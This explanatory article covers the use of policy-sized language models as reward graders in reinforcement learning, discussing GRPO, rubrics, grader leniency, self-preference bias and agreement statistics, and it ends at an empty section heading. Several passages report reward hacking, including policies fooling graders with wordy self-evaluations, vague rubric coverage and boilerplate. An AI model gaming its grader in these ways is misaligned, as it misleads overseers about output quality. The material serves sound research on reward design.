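# Using a policy-sized language model with the expert's grading prompt as a reward grader

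## The practice and why it is used

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes an output, a grader scores it, and the training algorithm makes outputs like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Scoring arithmetic or code takes little time or money, because a short script can compare the answer with the right one or run the tests. No script can do that for a short story or a research plan, so someone who knows the field has to read it and judge it.

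Training needs many such judgements. A modest run might score 64 outputs at every update of the model, or about 100,000 outputs over 1,600 updates. Large runs reach that total in four updates. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its model of that name, describes batches of 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 outputs per batch, most of them on coding tasks. An expert who spends ten minutes on each output would need more than 16,000 hours to grade the modest run, which is about eight years of full-time work. In three months, the same expert could grade perhaps 3,000 outputs.

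Developers write down how the expert grades and give those instructions to a language model, whose scores replace the expert's throughout training. It is often convenient to use a model about as strong as the one being trained, or a copy of it. Such a model can still be a useful grader because recognising a good story may well be easier than writing one, and because the grading instructions come from outside the model. However, if the model misreads the instructions, its scores will reflect those mistakes.

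The model in training is the *policy*, and the score its output earns is the *reward*. The *expert grader* is the judge whose opinion counts, either a person or a strong, expensive model. The *policy-sized grader* is a cheaper substitute about the size of the policy. Each grader works from a *grading prompt*, the full instructions that come with the output, covering what to value, how to reason before scoring, and which scale to use. In *zero-shot* use, the substitute gets the expert's grading prompt but no examples of the expert's grades, and it has not been fine-tuned on them.

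A grading prompt may contain a *rubric*, an explicit list of criteria, often with weights. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics of 7 to 20 items for questions in medicine and science, and classified each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A judge model can check each item separately, and the reward is then the weighted share of items that the answer satisfies. It can also read the whole list and give a single score. Many grading prompts have no rubric and instead describe a critic's taste in a paragraph or two.

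Developers sometimes pay for a stronger model as the grader, but even a policy-sized grader can take up a large share of a training run. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on 4,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark whose scoring criteria physicians wrote. They went through the conversations ten times and drew four answers per conversation on each pass. This produced 160,000 answers and, at about 11 criteria per answer, roughly 1.8 million judgements. Grading took 70 to 80% of the time of each step when the grader was an unchanging copy of Qwen3-32B running on as many processors as the training itself. When the policy graded its own answers instead, the time per step fell by up to 30% and the extra processors became unnecessary.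 A developer whose policy is already its strongest model also has no stronger model to use as the grader, so the only alternative is human graders.

### How scores become training

The studies above all used *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) or a close variant of it, an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. For each prompt the policy writes a group of outputs. The grader scores them, giving rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the algorithm converts each reward into an *advantage*:

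$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

GRPO then raises the probability of the outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest, and it caps how much any one update can gain from shifting those probabilities. The older method, proximal policy optimisation, estimated the expected reward with a second network, typically about as large as the policy. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's average reward instead.

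If four stories written for the same prompt score 62, 70, 58 and 66, the average is 64 and the standard deviation is about 4.5, so the advantages are −0.45, 1.34, −1.34 and 0.45. The advantages would be the same if a softer grader gave the stories 82, 90, 78 and 86, or if the grader squeezed the scores together, to 81, 85, 79 and 83. This is because the policy is trained only on the scores' relative positions within the group.

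That helps cheap graders a good deal, because they tend to be generous. Ye and colleagues had three models grade the untrained Qwen3-32B's answers to the hardest HealthBench questions. Qwen3-32B gave its own answers an average of 0.288, while GPT-4.1, the strongest grader they tested, gave them 0.147. If Qwen3-32B were equally generous to every answer in a group, its generosity would not affect training. But if it is more generous to long answers, for example, the policy learns to write long answers. A small bias towards one kind of answer may therefore do more harm than a large gap in average scores.

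The original algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* also included a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is initially the model that training began from. Such penalties are a standard way to limit *over-optimisation*, the stage of training at which the training grader's reward still rises while the expert's reward falls. Many later projects, including that of Ye and colleagues, leave the penalty out. This makes the policy freer, over long runs, to move towards whatever the grader scores highly.

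### A test with a stand-in expert

In May 2026 Christine Ye (not the Zhiling Ye who led the HealthBench work) and Joe Benton published a study of training in what they call fuzzy domains, where an expert can judge quality well but only for a small number of outputs. The study used two tasks. In one, the policy writes a story of about 1,000 words on a suggested topic. In the other, it reads a proposal for research on AI alignment (how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend) and writes a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. The experiment should take a full-time researcher about a week, with a computing budget of $30,000 a month.

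| | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Policy-sized grader | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Expert grader | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5, with extended reasoning |
| Outputs per update | 8 prompts × 8 outputs = 64 | 16 prompts × 8 outputs = 128 |
| Length limit | 5,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |

Qwen3-8B is a small open-weight model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters. Anthropic's Claude models include Haiku, a small, cheap line, and Opus, a much larger one. In both tasks, the expert writes a detailed critique and then gives a mark from 0 to 100. The policy-sized grader is the policy's own base model, and in the simplest condition it gets only the expert's grading prompt. The policy and the grader are the same network at the first update, but they differ after some hundreds of updates because training changes only the policy.

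A strong model plays the role of the human expert, an arrangement Ye and Benton describe as a scaled-down analogy. They can have the expert model evaluate the policy at any point in a run, and they can train a second policy on the expert model's own rewards to see how far perfect supervision would have taken the first. Both would hardly be practical with human experts. The setup is less realistic, however, because two language models may share preferences that a human editor would not, especially if both come from the same company. The policy-sized grader's scores might then match the expert model's more closely than they would match a person's. Ye and Benton also note that the expert model's feedback, though variable, is simpler than real expert preferences.

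Their study starts with the zero-shot grader, and most of their effort goes into improving it. They train until over-optimisation sets in, collect fresh grades from the expert, revise the grader and resume training. They revise it by rewriting its rubric, adding worked examples to its prompt, or fine-tuning it on the expert's critiques and scores. The study is small, with two tasks and one or two runs per method, and runs that differ only in their random seed can give noticeably different results. In the story task, they also trained without a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

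To compare such methods they need a common measure, and they use the *performance gap recovered*. Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study of what happens when a weak model supervises a strong one. As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) restates the definition, the floor is the performance of the weak supervisor, the ceiling is that of the strong model trained on correct labels, and the measure is how far the strong model gets from floor to ceiling when it learns from the weak supervisor's labels. In reward grading the floor is the policy before training and the ceiling is the policy trained on expert rewards:

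$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{policy trained on cheap rewards} - \text{starting policy}}{\text{policy trained on expert rewards} - \text{starting policy}}$$

The expert grader supplies all three scores. Suppose it gives the starting policy's stories an average of 40, and training on expert rewards raises that to 60. If training with a policy-sized grader instead raises the average to 47, it recovers 7 of the 20 available points, or 35%. Ye and Benton recovered at most 35% with methods that changed only the grader's prompt, and between 80 and 100% with fine-tuning.

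The ratio is negative if the policy-sized grader's rewards leave the policy worse than it was, and very noisy if training on the expert's rewards gains little. It also depends on which saved version of the policy one evaluates. If the policy's expert score rises from 40 to 47 and then falls back to 40, the version at the peak has recovered 35% of the gap and the final version has recovered none.

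### Earlier models that graded themselves

Between 2022 and 2025, researchers gradually went from using a separate network as the grader to using the policy itself. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) still used separate networks. To train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmfulness, they showed a language model, usually one that had only been pretrained, two candidate replies and one of 16 written principles, and asked which reply was less harmful. The prompt also contained worked examples, so the grading was not zero-shot. They then trained a *preference model*, a network that gives any reply a score, on the language model's 182,831 comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness. The policy learned from the preference model's scores, not directly from the language model's answers.

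*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) presents a method, direct RLAIF, that does without a preference model. (The abbreviations stand for reinforcement learning from AI feedback and from human feedback.) A preference model learns from the initial policy's outputs, and as training changes the policy, its new outputs resemble those less and less. Direct RLAIF instead prompts an ordinary language model to rate each output from 1 to 10 during training and uses the rating as the reward. The grader was PaLM 2 XS, the smallest version of the Google model used in the paper and the same size as the policy. For helpful dialogue, the grader was the same checkpoint from which the policy started. Human annotators preferred the trained policy to the starting one 66% of the time on that task and 74% of the time on summarising Reddit posts. This is about as close as the early work comes to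 the practice. The evidence comes from human judgments, but only on fairly easy tasks, where an ordinary annotator can judge the result.

A few months later Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, let the grader change along with the policy. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 1,630 examples of grading to train it as a judge. The model then wrote four replies to each prompt and scored each reply three times on a five-point scale. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies formed a pair, and the model learned from these pairs by direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. The improved model wrote and graded the next batch. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after the first round of learning from its own scores and to 20.4% after the second. The experiment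 stopped there, so it does not show what further rounds would have done.

By 2025, developers of large production models were using the idea. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used what it called a self-critique rubric reward for its open-weight model Kimi K2. Ye and colleagues describe this reward as comparing outputs in pairs against a limited set of rubrics. In their own method, the current policy checks each answer separately against criteria written for that question, partly in the hope that many specific criteria are harder to game than a few general ones.

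Gaming was a worry from the beginning. Bai and colleagues found that training improved their assistant up to a point, but too much made it overly harsh with some users and prone to boilerplate. It told people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts, including a question about whether white people are superior. The preference model presumably scored each such sentence as harmless, but nobody would have called a page of them good writing.

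*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind these methods, describes AI feedback as replacing the human's probability of preferring one output with a model's. It then matters how closely the two probabilities match and how the model's bias affects the policy that learns from it. A developer can check the match before training by having the policy-sized grader and the expert score the same sample of outputs. If the two rankings are somewhat similar but often disagree, the developer still has to decide whether to train on the policy-sized grader's scores, and for how long.

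## Setting up the grader

The developer of a policy-sized grader has to choose a prompt, a way of turning the grader's text into a number, and a copy of the model to do the grading. The developer also sets how long the grader reasons and how many times it grades each output.

### The grading prompt

In zero-shot use, the grader uses the expert's own prompt, so there is little to write. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) includes the prompts for both of its tasks. The story prompt gives the grader the role of an expert critic of creative writing and then describes its tastes. A great story must have logical coherence and a strong technical foundation, and any departure from these should be clearly intentional. The grader should generally not appreciate clichés, explicit philosophical musings or overwrought writing. It should have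 no preference among ideas or themes, since almost any idea can work if the writer executes it well. Nearly everything specific to this expert is in this short passage, so an editor who loved philosophical fiction could change one sentence and keep the rest of the prompt.

Next, the prompt explains that a language model is learning to write stories of around 1,000 words and that the scores will help rank them. It then gives the instructions the policy received, followed by the story. The grader needs the instructions because a good story can still be off the suggested topic.

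The grader first writes a detailed critique, which has to cite specific passages and consider the experience of reading the whole story. It then deliberates about the score in a separate section, and finally writes the number between tags so that a program can extract it. The order matters because a language model generates each token based on the text before it. If the score came first, it could not draw on the critique, and the critique would tend to justify the score already given.

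Scores run from 0 to 100. The grading prompt includes instructions to use the full range, avoid giving only round numbers, and make even differences of one or two points meaningful. This suits GRPO, which learns only from score differences within a group. If all eight stories written for a prompt score 75, the policy learns nothing from that group. But the instructions don't make the scores that precise. When Claude Opus 4.1, the expert in this task, graded the same story several times, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points, so a gap of one or two points between two stories, each graded once, is mostly chance.

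The prompt for experiment plans follows the same order but adds anchors, which are fixed points on the scale. A score of 0 is for a plan that an uninformed outsider might write, 50 is for one that a median alignment researcher might write, and 100 is for one from a world-class, highly experienced researcher. The story prompt has no anchors, only a statement that stronger stories get higher scores. Anchors should help because the grader scores one output at a time. Without them, it has no reference for what a 60 means and could give the same plan 60 in one call and 75 in the next.

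Anchors also have drawbacks. The grader must be able to estimate what a median researcher would write, and Opus 4.5 can probably do this better than Haiku 4.5. If all of a small policy's plans fall between the outsider and the median researcher, half the scale goes unused. Ye and Benton did not compare the same prompt with and without anchors, so the case for anchors rests on reasoning rather than a direct test.

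The plan prompt also repeats the policy's full task description, tells the grader to penalise plans that break off, and asks it to be reasonably suspicious of the plan's claims. That last instruction is worth copying into any prompt that will produce rewards, because training strengthens whatever persuades the grader. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier work in which policies learned to fool the grader by adding wordy evaluations of their own answers. In both of Ye and Benton's tasks, the policy puts its story or plan between tags, so a developer can pass only that part to the grader.

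### One score or a checklist

A developer whose expert can list what a good answer contains may prefer to have the grader check a rubric. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it does not, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The table shows two invented answers graded on a version of that question's rubric cut down to three criteria. Answer A gives only the right dose. Answer B recommends 400 milliequivalents (mEq), which is well over twice the right dose, but gives a good explanation of the medicine.

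| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Notes that the blood test indicates severe acidosis | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **1.0 / 2.0 = 0.5** | **1.0 / 2.0 = 0.5** |

An answer with the right dose and the explanation would earn 0.85, which seems fair. But A and B earn the same reward, although a doctor would much prefer A. The grader judged both answers correctly, but the weights let two lesser merits make up for a dangerous error.

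Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle. They got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric, with its categories, and asking for one score from 1 to 10. On HealthBench this gave relative gains of up to 31% over a judge that scored answers without a rubric. But they used GPT-4o-mini both to reward the policies and to evaluate them, so some of the gain may come from policies learning what that model tends to score highly.

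Another of their tests is more relevant to policy-sized graders. Judges of several sizes scored pairs of answers, in which a practitioner had approved one answer and the researchers had deliberately made the other worse. The rubric raised accuracy for every judge, and the smaller judges gained most, probably because a rubric puts some of the expertise in the prompt, so the grader needs less of its own. The rubrics have to be specific to the question, since a single generic list for every prompt did worse in training because it missed what each question required. The weights mattered less than one might expect. The HealthBench score was 38.8% without the category labels and 37.2% with them.

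Rubrics often include faults, such as "is overly verbose", and projects score these differently. Gunjal and colleagues reword each fault as a virtue, so that avoiding it earns credit. Mahmoud and colleagues keep the fault's wording but give credit for avoiding it. Ye and colleagues, in the HealthBench training at Ant Group, subtract points for each fault, divide by the total of the positive points, and raise any negative result to zero. Except for this floor at zero, the methods' scores for a given question differ only by a shift and a rescaling if the underlying weights are the same, and GRPO removes both when it computes advantages. With the floor, an answer whose penalties exceed its credits scores the same as an empty one, so the policy cannot learn that the empty one was better.

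Criteria that describe faults can be misgraded because the grader must report whether the fault is present, so a concise answer gets "false" for "is overly verbose". The template from Mahmoud and colleagues includes several worked examples of this, which a small grader may well need. It also asks for an explanation before each verdict and checks all the criteria in one call, whereas Ye and colleagues make a separate call for each criterion. When Mahmoud and colleagues tried separate calls on medical answers, agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. Their graders ranged from GPT-4o-mini to frontier models, so a developer with an 8-billion-parameter grader should repeat the test before relying on single calls.

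Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, ask the grader to list faults instead of giving a verdict directly. Their policy writes research plans, and a copy of the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, grades each plan against ten criteria that another model extracted from a published paper on the problem. For each criterion, the grader checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as giving a detailed, specific solution or having no overlooked flaws, and lists any that it violates. The plan meets the criterion only if the list is empty. In early experiments, they found that this gave more grounded scores than asking for a yes or no or for a number. A model that tends to approve may be less generous when asked to look for faults. The policy never sees the criteria, so the grader has extra information from the paper, which helps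 a model grade work it could not have produced.

Rubrics reward coverage, and covering more points takes more words. Goel and colleagues saw plans grow much longer in early runs, so they penalised any final plan over a strict length limit but set no limit on the policy's reasoning.

A short story on a three-word topic doesn't lend itself to a list of ten requirements. For such tasks, the natural starting point is an overall score and a paragraph describing the expert's taste. The expert's feedback can later suggest a rubric.

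### Frozen copy or current policy

The grader can be a frozen copy of the policy from before training, or the current policy itself. Goel and colleagues started with frozen copies, as did Ye and Benton, while Ye and colleagues tried both.

Using the current policy as the grader could fail if the policy gets worse at grading as it learns to do something else. Ye and colleagues tested for this with HealthBench's meta-evaluation, which compares a grader's verdicts with those of physicians and reports macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Each F1 score combines how often the grader is right when it gives that verdict with how often it gives that verdict when physicians do. Qwen3-32B scored 0.670 before training with a frozen grader and 0.675 afterwards. With reasoning switched off, the scores were 0.660 and 0.664. The gains are tiny, but grading did not get worse, so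 they tried the current policy as the grader. Those runs ended somewhat ahead of the run with the frozen copy.

Their policy was trained to answer medical questions and also graded answers to them. A policy trained only to write stories for a thousand updates might lose more of its ability to write critiques. Its grading may also get worse if its writing degenerates.

A frozen copy also makes the training record easier to interpret. If the average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.50 under a frozen grader, the policy has learned to write outputs that this grader prefers. Under a changing grader, the same rise may come from softer grading of the same outputs. For this reason, Ye and colleagues could not compare training rewards between their two kinds of run. They also cite a finding that a model training on its own scores can accumulate bias. For a first run, the frozen copy seems the better choice,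 particularly if the developer has paid for expert grades to check it, because that check applies only to the grader tested, and the current policy differs from that grader after the first update.

### Reasoning and temperature

Qwen3 models can answer immediately or reason at length first. Ye and colleagues' scores suggest that reasoning improves grading, by an amount that varies from model to model. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.010 lower, about a quarter of the gap between it and GPT-4.1, which scored 0.709. The much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 0.055 lower, more than that entire gap. A developer therefore cannot assume that reasoning will help another model by the same amount, even within one family.

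These tests also asked for a yes or no on a single criterion. Reasoning might matter more for judging a whole story, which takes more thought, although a prompt that asks for a critique already makes the model reason in its visible answer. Ye and Benton ran Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode. They allowed Haiku 4.5 up to 16,000 tokens for each grading, over five times the limit for the plans it graded. A tight limit is risky because a grading that is cut off contains no score. Retrying it is better than recording a zero, which would lower the policy's reward just because the grader wrote too much.

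Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, hardly affected accuracy. Qwen3-32B scored between 0.668 and 0.671 at six settings from 0 to 1.0. Temperature matters mainly for repeated grading, because at 0 a model gives nearly the same answer every time and a second grading adds almost nothing.

### Grading each output several times

In their runs with prompted graders, Ye and Benton averaged six gradings of each story by Qwen3-8B and three of each plan by Haiku 4.5. To see what this achieves, split the score from grading $k$ of an output $y$ into three parts:

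$$s_k(y) = q(y) + b(y) + \varepsilon_k$$

Here $q$ is the score the expert would give on average, $b$ is the grader's bias on that output, which is the same in every grading, and $\varepsilon_k$ is random error. Averaging $n$ gradings does not change $q$ or $b$. If the random errors are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the random error of the average has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$.

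If one story deserves 64 and another 60, and the grader's random error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6 points, the weaker story scores higher 32% of the time when each is graded once. Averaging three gradings per story reduces this to 21%, and averaging six reduces it to 12%. Averaging also raises the correlation with the expert's scores by an amount that a developer can calculate.

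Now suppose the weaker story ends with a paragraph on the nature of time, and Qwen3-8B gives such endings 5 extra points despite the instruction about philosophical musings. The weaker story now has an expected lead of 1 point. Averaging more gradings makes this mistake more consistent, so the weaker story wins 55% of the time with one grading per story, 61% with six, and almost always with very many.

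Training averages out much of the random error. An undeserved high score for one story pushes the policy in an arbitrary direction, and over hundreds of updates these pushes largely cancel. Random error therefore mostly slows training, while a bias pushes the policy the same way at every update. Grading each story several times helps when noise hides the real differences within a group, but it gives little protection against over-optimisation.

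### What grading costs

Ye and Benton's settings need 384 gradings per update in both tasks, with 64 stories graded six times each or 128 plans graded three times each. Across 1,600 updates, that is more than 600,000 gradings, each with its own critique. Ye and colleagues graded 128 answers once each per step, but used a separate call for each of about 11 criteria. This took roughly 1,400 calls per step, though each call covered only one criterion.

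Grading took a smaller share of each step in their published timings than the 70 to 80% they estimated. Early in training, a step took 390 seconds, of which 254 (65%) were spent computing rewards. Near the end, a step took 510 seconds, of which 285 (56%) were spent on rewards. The share fell because the policy's answers grew longer and took more time to generate.

When the policy did the grading, training steps took 35% less time early on and 25% less near the end. The frozen grader had also occupied 32 processors beyond the 32 used for training, so total processor time per step fell by nearly two thirds. Ye and colleagues caution that such figures depend closely on the implementation.

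A developer who wants to save money can reduce the number of grading calls before giving up the frozen copy. Checking all the criteria in one call cuts the number of calls by a factor of about eleven in this example. Reducing the repeated gradings from six to three raises the random error by about 40% but doesn't change the bias.

### Leniency

Qwen3-32B gave its own HealthBench answers an average score of 0.288, about twice the 0.147 that GPT-4.1 gave them. Kimi K2, which agrees with physicians more than Qwen3-32B does but less than GPT-4.1 does, gave them 0.250. Ye and colleagues attribute the weaker graders' higher scores to grading errors. GRPO would cancel the excess if it were the same for every answer.

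When Qwen3-30B-A3B makes a grading error, it is almost always too lenient. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several graders with the majority verdict of three frontier models on answers to 1,000 medical questions. In 37.1% of all its verdicts, Qwen3-30B-A3B marked a criterion as met when the majority marked it unmet, and it did the reverse in only 1.0%. For the much stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 4.8% and 3.2%. A grader can give unearned credit only on criteria that an answer fails, so bad answers receive more of it than good ones.

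Even this is less harmful than it sounds, as long as the grader is equally careless with every failed criterion. Suppose an answer deserves a share $S$ of the credit and the grader wrongly passes a fraction $p$ of what it fails. The expected score is then

$$S + p(1 - S) = p + (1 - p)S$$

With $p$ at one half, an answer that deserves 0.2 gets 0.6, and one that deserves 0.8 gets 0.9. The gap shrinks from 0.6 to 0.3, but the order stays the same, and GRPO widens the gap again when it divides by the standard deviation. The result is noisier, though, because the real differences are now smaller relative to the random ones.

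The grader's errors do harm when $p$ depends on how the policy writes. Suppose two answers each meet four of ten criteria. The first omits the other six, and the grader wrongly passes one of them. The second mentions all six vaguely, and the grader wrongly passes five. The answers score 5 and 9, so GRPO will make vague mentions more common. Comparing the graders' average scores cannot distinguish this from harmless leniency, so the developer has to compare the two graders on multiple outputs to the same prompt.

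### Preference for its own outputs

A policy-sized grader that is a copy of the policy also grades its own work, or something close to it. It may favour that work even when it grades with a rubric in which each criterion is narrow. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested for this bias with twelve models that graded their own and one another's outputs. They measured how often a judge wrongly passed an output on criteria it failed. They then divided the rate for the judge's own outputs by the rate for outputs from unrelated model families, which separates favouritism from general leniency. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

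The table gives the ratio for some of the judges on three benchmarks. A program can check every criterion in IFEval, which tests whether models follow simple instructions such as avoiding commas, and in LiveCodeBench, which tests code. HealthBench has no such check, so the reference there is the majority vote of five models.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 1.06 | 2.21 | 0.96 |
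| Qwen3 30B | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.71 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |

Haiku 4.5, the grader in Ye and Benton's plan task, was 71% more likely to pass its own failing code than failing code from unrelated models, but it was slightly stricter with its own medical answers. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code, a ratio of 20. However, it was also the most accurate judge of code in the study, and a judge that rarely makes mistakes about other models' work can reach a high ratio with few mistakes about its own. Most of the IFEval ratios are not statistically distinguishable from 1. The HealthBench ratios probably understate the effect, because the reference vote includes a model from every family in the test. Self-preference clearly exists under rubrics, but it varies so much with the model and the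 task that no single figure applies to a new setup.

A grader's bias toward its own work matters less for GRPO than for ranking different models. On HealthBench, this bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, which could reorder a leaderboard. In GRPO, every output in a group comes from the same policy, so a uniform bonus for the grader's own work cancels out. The bonus still distorts later comparisons between the trained policy and other companies' models, so a developer should use a different judge for those.

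A mistake that the policy and the grader share does not cancel out. Suppose the base model wrongly treats a certain control condition as adequate. Six of the eight plans in a group rely on it, and two happen to use a better one. A grader that makes the same mistake will prefer the six, and training will make the better design rarer. Such errors could explain part of the LiveCodeBench result, since a model that writes faulty code may well miss the same fault when grading it. Pombal and colleagues' ratio cannot separate these shared errors from a preference for a familiar style.

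More reasoning did not reduce self-preference in the IFEval tests. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced it, with equal or better accuracy, but did not eliminate it. Most of the benefit came from including good judges, and a smaller part from the variety of families. A developer who already grades each output six times could divide those gradings among two or three small models from different families, provided the added models grade about as well as the first.

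## Measuring agreement with a stronger grader

To compare the two graders before training, a developer has the policy write several outputs for each of a few dozen prompts, scores every output with both graders, and calculates how well the scores agree. A difference in average scores matters little, because GRPO removes it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that score essays, describes two models that correlated equally well with human scores, though their scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. The severe model and the lenient one might have been equally good reward graders. The developer therefore needs a statistic that is unaffected by severity and measures whether the graders give higher scores to the same outputs.

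### Pearson and Spearman correlation

Suppose the expert gives output $i$ the score $e_i$ and the policy-sized grader gives it $g_i$. With bars for averages, the *Pearson correlation* is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (e_i - \bar e)(g_i - \bar g)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (e_i - \bar e)^2 \, \sum_i (g_i - \bar g)^2}}$$

The correlation $r$ is 1 when the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and near 0 when the two graders' scores have little or no linear relationship. Adding 20 points to all of one grader's scores, or halving them, leaves $r$ unchanged.

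The *Spearman correlation* is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. The developer ranks the outputs by each grader's scores, gives tied outputs the average of the ranks they share, and puts the ranks into the formula above. With $n$ outputs, no ties, and a difference of $d_i$ between the two ranks of output $i$, this simplifies to

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Ye and Benton use a Pearson correlation. They calculate it on advantages, separately for each prompt, and average the results over prompts:

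$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_y[A_{\text{exp}} A_{\text{pr}} \mid x]}{\sigma[A_{\text{exp}} \mid x]\;\sigma[A_{\text{pr}} \mid x]}\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an output, and $\sigma$ is a standard deviation within the group. $A_{\text{exp}}$ is the advantage under the expert's scores, and $A_{\text{pr}}$ is the advantage under the scores of the policy-sized grader, called the proxy. Advantages average zero within a group, so the fraction is the Pearson correlation between the two graders' scores for that prompt. The symbol $\rho$ is easy to misread because it often stands for Spearman's rank correlation elsewhere.

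The two statistics usually come out close together, but a single very bad output can separate them. Suppose two graders score four stories for one prompt:

| | Story 1 (breaks off halfway) | Story 2 | Story 3 | Story 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 5 | 60 | 62 | 64 |
| Policy-sized grader | 10 | 74 | 72 | 70 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.99, mostly because both graders score the broken story far below the others. The Spearman correlation, which uses only ranks, is 0.2 because the grader reverses the expert's order for the three finished stories.

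GRPO's update depends on the distances between scores, so Pearson correlation describes it better than Spearman does. The grader's scores give advantages of −1.73, 0.65, 0.58 and 0.50, and training on this group would mainly make unfinished stories rarer, which would also raise the expert's scores. But once the policy always finishes its stories, every group will look like the last three stories here, where the correlation between the grader and the expert is −1. If Pearson is well above Spearman, the developer should recalculate both without the worst outputs.

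Pearson can be lower than Spearman when a grader gives most outputs similar scores. If the expert gives four outputs 40, 45, 50 and 55 and the grader gives them 60, 61, 62 and 90, Spearman is 1 and Pearson is 0.81. Some small graders bunch their scores much more than this. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) tests judges on research-level mathematics. In it, two Qwen3 models gave most solutions close to 10 on a scale of 1 to 10, while two GPT-OSS models used much more of the scale.

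If a grader gives every output in a group the same score, the scores have zero standard deviation and neither correlation is defined for that group. Leaving such groups out makes the grader look better than it is, since the policy would learn nothing from them. Counting their correlations as zero is more cautious.

Spearman correlation is convenient for comparing prompts that use different scales. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* also tried its two GPT-OSS judges with two other prompts, one asking for 0 to 7 points and one for a verdict of correct or incorrect. When each judge's scores were averaged over 64 calls per solution, its rankings under the different prompts had Spearman correlations above 0.9 with each other.

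Studies of model judges also report the *intraclass correlation*, which usually measures absolute agreement and so falls when one grader is more generous than the other. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, used it to compare human and model ratings on three scales and found the best agreement on a scale of 0 to 5. That is a good reason to choose this scale when the scores themselves matter, but weak evidence for using it in GRPO, because a scale with so few steps would produce many ties among eight stories of similar quality.

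### Within each prompt or across all of them

A developer who puts all the scores from all the prompts into one calculation can get a badly misleading answer. The following scores are invented:

| | Expert | Policy-sized grader | Correlation within the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 30, 34, 38, 42 | 58, 56, 54, 52 | −1 |
| Prompt 2 | 70, 74, 78, 82 | 88, 86, 84, 82 | −1 |

Over all eight outputs, the Pearson correlation is 0.93 and the Spearman correlation is 0.52. Both are positive only because the second prompt led to better stories and both graders scored those stories higher. Within each prompt, the grader ranks the stories in the exact reverse of the expert's order. GRPO compares outputs only with others for the same prompt, so with this grader it would reinforce the stories the expert liked least.

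The pooled correlation can also understate how well a grader ranks stories within a topic, for example when the grader scores some topics 20 points too high. Ye and Benton list the pooled correlation as a second statistic and warn that it may be biased when one grader systematically favours certain groups of outputs.

Most published comparisons of judges with people pool their data in this way because their purpose is to evaluate models. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning in German law, reports a Pearson correlation of 0.76 between GPT-5.4-mini's scores and the average scores of several human reviewers across its whole validation subset. This correlation shows that the judge can tell strong solutions from weak ones in general, but it doesn't measure how well the judge would rank eight attempts at the same case by the same policy, which are probably much more alike.

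Averaging within-prompt correlations hides how much they vary from prompt to prompt. An average of 0.4 could come from a grader that reaches 0.4 on every prompt, or from one that reaches 0.8 on half of them and 0 on the rest. Li and colleagues found that pooled reliability masked large differences between benchmarks, and the same could easily happen between kinds of prompt. The developer can easily plot the correlation for each prompt and look for topics on which the grader fails.

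### The ceiling set by noise

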